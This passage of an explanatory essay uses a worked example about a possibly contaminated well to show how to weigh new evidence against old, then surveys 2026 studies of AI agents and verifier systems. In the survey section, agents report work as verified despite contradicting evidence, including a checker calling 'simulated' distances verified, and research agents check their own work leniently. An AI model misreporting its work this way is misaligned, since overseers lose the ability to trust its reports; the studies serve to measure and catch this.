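2. Ask how the new item could exist if the claim it supports were false.
3. Count how many independent findings the earlier evidence contains.
4. Ask whether those findings tested this claim.
5. Ask whether the world has changed since then.
6. Look for the test that would best separate the remaining explanations.
7. Record the judgment so that somebody can reopen it.

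The reviewer should write down the exact claim in question, because findings that seem to conflict may concern different things. "The water is clean" could mean that the well held no harmful bacteria in June, or that it is free of one particular bacterium today. The reviewer should do this before studying the new report, since a striking photograph can lead the reviewer to consider only what it shows.

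A reviewer can ask how the report of contamination could exist if the well were clean. Somebody may have swapped two bottles or used dirty glassware. The chances of particular accidents like these are easier to estimate than the source's overall error rate, which limits how much any single report can prove.

A reviewer can scrutinize the logbook's ten readings as closely as the report by counting how many are independent and asking what they tested. A reviewer who examines only the readings or only the report will side too easily with the other.

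### The well, step by step

Each answer in the second column of this table keeps the ten readings at full weight. Together, the answers give a 9% chance that the well was contaminated. The third column changes one answer at a time, and the fourth gives the resulting chance of contamination.

| Step | Answer for the well | A different answer | Chance of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | "This bacterium was in the well when the inspector filled the laboratory's bottle"; even odds at the start | Only one well in ten in the district is bad | 1% |
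| 2. Report if false | 1% chance: 0.9% from swapped bottles, 0.1% from faulty chemistry | Numbered seals rule out a swap, which leaves 0.1% | 49% |
| 3. Independence | Repeated tests of the same samples show no common cause, so ten readings count as ten | The ten readings are worth five | 76% |
| 4. Relevance | The kit detects this bacterium as often as it detects others | There is a 1% chance that the kit is blind to it | 52% |
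| 5. Change | The inspector filled the bottle on the day of the last clean reading | He filled it a year later, and one well in twenty goes bad each year | 84% |
| 6. Best test | Send a fresh bottle to a second laboratory | The second laboratory finds contamination | 91% |
| | | The second laboratory finds none | 0.1% |
| 7. Record | Keep all the readings, the report and these answers, marked "probably clean, open" | The first laboratory admits that it swapped the bottles | 0.1% |

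Small doubts add up, so a reviewer who allows for both a 1% chance that the kit can't detect this bacterium and a 1% chance that the well went bad between the last reading and the laboratory's sample arrives at 68%. The table also shows which doubts are worth checking. Trying the kit on a sample that contains the bacterium can settle the first doubt in an afternoon, but it would hardly matter whether the laboratory's chemistry fails once in a thousand samples or once in two thousand.

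A determined reviewer could still choose answers that protect her first opinion. Writing them down doesn't prevent this, but it lets someone else dispute her 1% estimate for swapped bottles without disputing the whole conclusion.

### Choosing the next test

The most useful test is one whose result depends on which explanation is true. Given the answers in the second column, the report has three possible explanations, and the likeliest by far is a swapped bottle:

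| Explanation | Chance after the report | Likely result: same bottle again | Likely result: fresh bottle, second laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory swapped two bottles | 82% | Contaminated | Clean |
| The chemistry was faulty | 9% | Clean | Clean |
| The well was contaminated | 9% | Contaminated | Contaminated |

Only a new sample from the well can show whether the bottle was swapped or the well is contaminated. The reviewer should expect that sample to be clean about nine times in ten.

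The second laboratory should not know what the first one found. If it did, its staff might look harder for the same bacterium, and the two results would no longer be fully independent.

### Closing a well that is probably clean

Whether the well is clean and whether to drink from it are separate questions. Closing the well makes sense when

chance of contamination × cost of drinking bad water > cost of closing the well

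Suppose bottled water will cost the village $1,000 until the second laboratory reports, and drinking from a contaminated well would cause an outbreak costing $100,000. Closing the well is worthwhile if the chance of contamination is above 1%. At 9%, leaving it open has an expected cost of about $9,000, so the village should close it even though it is 91% likely to be clean. Before the report, at 0.1%, the expected cost was only $100. If the second laboratory finds nothing, the chance drops back to 0.1% and the village should reopen the well.

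The answer would change if closing the well were riskier. If the villagers' only other water came from a river that is contaminated one day in five, they would be better off using the well, and even better off if they boiled its water.

The record should give the belief and the action separately, for instance "probably clean; closed until the second result". Otherwise a neighbor who has heard about the report may take the closed well as further evidence that the water is bad, and so count the report twice. Larger decisions can be misread in the same way. When the World Health Organization paused its hydroxychloroquine trial over the Surgisphere paper, the pause was a precaution, not further evidence that the drug was dangerous.

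### Contrary evidence that nobody used

The procedure assumes that a reviewer will act on contrary evidence, but AI agents often don't. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together on questions or programming tasks. In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed. The agents acted on it in seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

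Seven in 68 is not a general rate, because the sample contained only failures. It left out any run in which an agent noticed the contradiction and recovered. The language model Claude read and labeled the runs, and the researchers had not yet had people check its work. In runs where people had labeled the decisive mistake, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label 59% of the time.

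Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief. A typical response changed the agent's next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. They based this on reading the records and did not rerun the agents with such a reviewer.

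Scientific agents also accept results despite contradictory evidence. An agent in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measurement showed three. The agent noted the discrepancy and kept the molecule as its final answer. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), researchers who read 64 submissions from nine research agents found a recurring pattern of agents checking their own work too leniently and accepting results that the evidence contradicted. Claude Fable 5, one of the nine, acknowledged that its method missed a required target, then reported the shortfall as a limitation instead of trying another approach.

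*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) ran a more controlled test by altering the data behind biological questions. When the data were only shuffled or items renamed, agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, the same rate as when they were simply rerun. When the evidence was reversed, 61% of runs followed the reversed evidence and 30% kept the original answer. When the evidence was removed, only 35% of runs stated that the data could not answer the question, and 84% of those still gave the original answer.

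Some of this persistence could be reasonable, since a scientist may distrust data that contradict well-established biology, just as the reviewer distrusts a lone report about a well with ten clean tests. But most runs that kept their answer never mentioned a conflict, and when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, agents followed it only slightly more often, in 67% of runs. In the candidate puzzles described earlier, models made the opposite mistake and abandoned a sound conclusion after losing one reason for it. Those puzzles gave the models nothing else to rely on, while the biology agents may have remembered the expected answer.

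### Models against medical reviewers

In medicine, researchers can compare a model's judgment with that of experts who reconcile conflicting studies. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions drawn from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organization whose volunteer experts collect and assess medical trials. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. A model could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The models received the studies that the experts had used, as full texts or abstracts.

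The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the experts on 62.4% of the questions. It matched them 92% of the time when every study individually supported their conclusion, but 41% of the time when none did. Experts are most useful on the second kind of question, where several inconclusive trials may show a clear effect when pooled, or several impressive ones may be too weak to trust.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study showed. If it misread a study when classifying it, it probably misread it again when answering, and both mistakes would count toward the gap. The models also tended not to call an effect uncertain, and scored worst when that was the right answer. The researchers also tried a longer prompt with instructions to summarize each study's design and grade its evidence, but the models still gave weak studies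 too much weight. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### A list of sources with and without a rule

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether laying out the evidence clearly fixes such problems, using 500 invented scenarios. In the central comparison, two sources supported different answers. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two track records, changed nothing else, and measured how far the models' choices moved. Always choosing the source with the better record would produce a shift of 100 percentage points.

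Most of the 13 models could identify the source with the better record, but many ignored that record when choosing. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by the full 100 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 and GPT-5.4's by 6. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but its choices did not shift at all.

The researchers then gave three of the Qwen models the same facts in clearer forms. One version restated the facts in prose, another listed them by source in a ledger, and the last added to the ledger a general rule for weighing evidence that did not reveal an answer.

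| What the prompt contained | Effect of exchanging the records: Qwen3.5-27B | Effect of exchanging the records: Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The original account | 1.0 points | 4.6 points |
| The facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Arranging the facts in a ledger added little or nothing beyond restating them, while the rule added 39 points for one model and 47 for the other. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, exchanging the records had an effect of less than one point in every version, although the rule did make the model more sensitive to whether reports came from separate observations. An AI reviewer of the well may therefore need an explanation of how error rates should affect the conclusion, as well as a logbook that lists them.

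The rule had the drawback of making Qwen3.5-27B give about 12 points less weight to when events had happened, though still more than it did with the original account. Some of the benefit of a clearer prompt also had nothing to do with its contents, since adding irrelevant text of the same length cut the effect of report order from 42 points to 16 in one model and from 27 to 12 in the other. A rule can also be wrong for the case at hand. Shao and colleagues told strong models to use only each source's earliest report, which made them discard independent evidence.

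### Confident beliefs that never fell

Writing down beliefs and evidence makes a reviewer's reasoning easier to inspect. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, note an earlier finding that research agents ignored evidence in about two thirds of their runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only about a quarter of cases. They built a protocol that makes an agent use evidence and revise its beliefs openly. The agent registers each hypothesis with a starting probability, which it can change only by attaching evidence that it certifies as sound. It may declare a hypothesis supported at 80% or above and refuted at 20% or below. All entries stay in the log.

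In a trial of the protocol, GPT-5.5 agents investigated three questions about which crystal structures a computer model favors. An agent that used ordinary planning spent 83% of its recorded reasoning steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, the agent updated its beliefs regularly, and some hypotheses that began below even odds ended up supported, while others moved the opposite way. But every hypothesis that started above 70% ended up supported, and none ever fell below even odds.

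Takahara and Mizoguchi offer two readings. The agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested its favorites hard enough. The first reading has some support, since the agent tended to give its highest starting probabilities to hypotheses it had built by combining or refining ones it had already tested. The second also has some support, because if ten unrelated hypotheses each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be only 11%. But the real hypotheses were related, which makes it less surprising that they all held up, so the results don't show which reading is right.

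The protocol requires the agent to state a new probability after each piece of evidence, but not how strong that evidence is. A reader of the log can see that a certain test moved a belief from 80% to 90%, but can't tell from the numbers alone whether the test justified that move. Asking the agent for a likelihood ratio before it runs each test would make its reasoning easier to challenge. The same agent also certifies the evidence and revises the belief, and Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest a separate auditor as the next step.

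Less capable models benefited less from it. GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one run GPT-4.1 did its calculations without linking any results to a hypothesis.

### Judging before seeing earlier verdicts

A reviewer who reads earlier conclusions first may just agree with them. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against this while copying results from papers on prostate cancer trials into a table with 133 columns. One agent reads the whole paper and another searches it for each item. A third agent reconciles their answers, but first fills in the values itself. The software withholds the other agents' answers until the third agent has finished this step, so its independence does not depend on it following an instruction.

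This did not make the final table more accurate than the best single agent's. The full system scored 91.7%, while the searching agent alone scored 92.3% with less computing. The system helped by choosing which entries a human should review. It flagged 15.6% of them, mostly because the two agents' answers differed, and these contained 40% of the errors. Correcting those errors would raise accuracy to 95.2%, compared with 93.5% if the reviewer corrected the same number of randomly chosen entries from the searching agent. All three agents ran on one language model, so any mistake they shared could go unflagged.

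Ahuja and colleagues also tried accepting an entry only if a separate checking agent could reproduce it, but 53% of the entries this rule rejected were correct. A checker's failure to find a number doesn't show whether the number is missing or the checker looked in the wrong place. An independent second opinion is therefore a good way for a reviewer of the well to decide what to look at next, but a poor reason to reject a finding.

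### Requiring two refutations

Some designers require more evidence to refute a claim than to confirm it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for agents that operate phones and computers. If an agent reports saving a note, the reviewer inspects files, databases and screens to see whether it did. The reviewer can confirm a requirement from one lasting record, such as a saved file with the right text, but refutes it only when two separate checks do. Otherwise, it abstains.

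On a set of phone tasks, this reviewer wrongly passed 7.7% of the failed attempts, while a program that a model wrote to check each task wrongly passed 16.9%. In scientific software the figures were 5.4% and 21.7%. The reviewer left the harder cases undecided. It decided only 82% of the phone tasks and 70% of the scientific ones, and was right in 95% and 92% of those. In one comparison on phone tasks, it used more than twice as much text per task as the written program and took 97 seconds instead of 60.

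Sun, Yu and colleagues also compared two ways of combining repeated reviews of the same attempt. Their rule kept whatever verdict the reviews reached and abstained if two verdicts conflicted. It wrongly failed two successful attempts, while a majority vote wrongly failed about 20, mainly because it counted an abstention as a vote for failure even though it meant only that the reviewer couldn't tell.

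Requiring two refutations makes sense for files because a reviewer who can't find a file may have opened the wrong folder, whereas a file with exactly the right text is hard to explain away. In the village, the clean readings are the failures to find something, and they come from a kit that misses 45% of contaminated samples, while the laboratory reports a positive find. Extra caution should therefore depend on how easily each kind of evidence goes wrong, not on whether it agrees with the existing view.

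Requiring a fixed number of refutations also doesn't account for the prior odds. For the well, two independent reports are about right, because one leaves the probability of contamination at 9% and two raise it to 91%. If the prior odds for clean water were only 10 to 1, a single report would bring the probability of contamination to 91%, and waiting for another would waste time. At a million to one, the well would almost certainly be clean even after two reports. The rule also misses real problems when the checks are weak. A kit that catches 55% of contaminated wells would catch only 30% if two positive results in a row were required.

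### Admitting only conclusive refutations

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, in which one conclusive refutation is enough to reject the work. A weaker sign of trouble counts as a failed check, which keeps the system from passing the work but doesn't prove the work wrong. Under this rule, the laboratory's report would move the well from "verified clean" to "not verified" as long as a swapped bottle was still possible. "Not verified" is a good description of a well that is probably clean but needs another test.

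The system divides the work among six AI roles. One role lists what a finished task must achieve. It is given the task but not the agent's account of what it did, so the agent cannot redefine success. Ordinary software, not an AI role, combines the results into a verdict.

The system ranked 36 sets of attempts at programming tasks, each containing both correct and incorrect attempts. It placed a correct attempt first, or tied for first, in 30 sets. Having the same model score the attempts from their transcripts did so in 24. When the system instead reviewed an agent's work in progress, the agent solved 73 of 87 programming tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37.

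A single item can properly outweigh a large body of tests. In one case, an agent had written a fast program for a calculation on tables of numbers. The program passed the benchmark's official tests and the agent's own tests on 500 random tables of each size. The reviewing system then found that it gave the wrong answer for a two-by-two table with some entries vastly larger than others. The random tables had all contained numbers of similar size, so they had not tested for this failure.

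Reviewing an attempt took tens of minutes, while producing it took about three, and reviewing during the work made the whole process roughly ten times slower. Requiring conclusive evidence did not prevent every wrong refutation. In two of the six sets that the system got wrong, it rejected the only correct attempt because it read one clause of the task too literally. In two others, it passed a wrong attempt after checking it against the agent's own output.

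A stronger model avoided some of these errors. The weaker model had rejected one correct attempt because a damaged record didn't show a version number, while the stronger one did not treat the missing line as proof of a wrong version. But both models rejected a correct program for using a standard component that the task had not listed. Because they misread the instructions in the same way, their two rejections do not count as independent evidence against the program.

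### Letting challengers reopen the record

A record is useful to a later reviewer only if new evidence can change it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of judgments, open to revision, about whether claims in AI-written research reports are true. Doctoral-level specialists judged claims in their own fields, including hidden test claims whose answers the researchers already knew. The specialists got only 60.8% of the test claims right.

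In each of three later rounds, an AI checker judged the same claims and gave its evidence. Where it disagreed with the record, a specialist compared the two sets of reasons and decided whether to change the entry. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80%, then 85%, then 90.9%, as the researchers brought in stronger checkers. Four out of five hidden claims were planted errors, so the figures mostly measure how well people caught those. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the same claims again.

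The specialists changed their minds about four times in five when the checker was right and they had been wrong, but only about one time in six when it was wrong and they had been right. The whole collection took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the main test set, the first round of judgments took about two thirds of the experts' time, and reopening them in three rounds of challenges took the remaining third.

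Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, under which an entry changed only if an AI auditor agreed with the specialist. The rule raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second round of challenges, but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third. The extra approval blocked some mistaken changes at first and some corrections later.
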